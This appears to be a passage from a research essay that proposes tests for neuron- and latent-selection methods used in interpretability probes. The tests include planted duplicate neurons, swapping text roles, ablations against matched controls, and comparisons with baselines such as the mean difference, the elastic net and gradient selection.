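Planted labels can't show what a network uses, so the next test needs a network whose workings are known, such as the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues trained on a hidden Markov model. It would be useful to give each of its neurons a duplicate with the same inputs but no connection to later layers. The duplicates' activations match the originals exactly, so a method that sees only activations and labels can't do better than 50 per cent precision on average, unless it is told which are which. An intervention step should remove the duplicates. If half the selected neurons are still duplicates after $d$ is chosen by intervention, that step tunes the probe's direction without correcting its choice of neurons.

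In the third test, the researcher estimates the subspace on one kind of text, fits the weights on a second and measures accuracy on a third, then swaps the roles of the texts and repeats the process. If the lists were very different but the accuracy was similar, that would mean the list describes the text more than the network.

The last test is to ablate the selected variables in a real language model and compare the effect with that of ablating unselected ones. Blicharz and Grunwald copied their selected coordinates from AI-written texts into human ones, which flipped 1 to 8 per cent of predictions, at least ten times as many as copying random sets of the same size. But the predictions came from a second probe, not from BERT. Coordinates chosen for their weight in one probe will naturally affect the predictions of another probe trained on the same task, whether or not BERT uses them.

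The outcome should therefore be the model's own output, and the controls should match the selected variables in layer, number, and frequency and size of activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) chooses its control latents only from those that received an attribution score on at least one training example, because removing a latent that never changes would not give a useful comparison. The ablation should also act on the token that the probe reads. Guo and colleagues found that in three of their models, about 30 to 37 per cent of the selected latents affected the output when removed, although a probe on the last token implied no effect. Almost all of those latents were active only on earlier tokens.

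The method should be compared, at equal list sizes, with the mean difference, L1 weights, the elastic net, the largest weights of a ridge probe, and ordinary PCA with its small rows cut off. The last comparison would show whether FPS improves the selection enough to justify its extra computation. Selection by gradient would be a harder baseline to beat. In Guo and colleagues' tests on held-out prompts, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight on every task in every model, partly because the gradient sets were chosen for their effect on the same output.

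SuffPCR would pass if removing its list changed the concept's output more than removing matched controls did, and at least as much as removing the list from the mean difference. It would fail if removing one concept's list disturbed unrelated concepts as much as the concept itself. Avoiding this is probably the hardest requirement, because the method draws its lists for different concepts from the same few high-variance groups.
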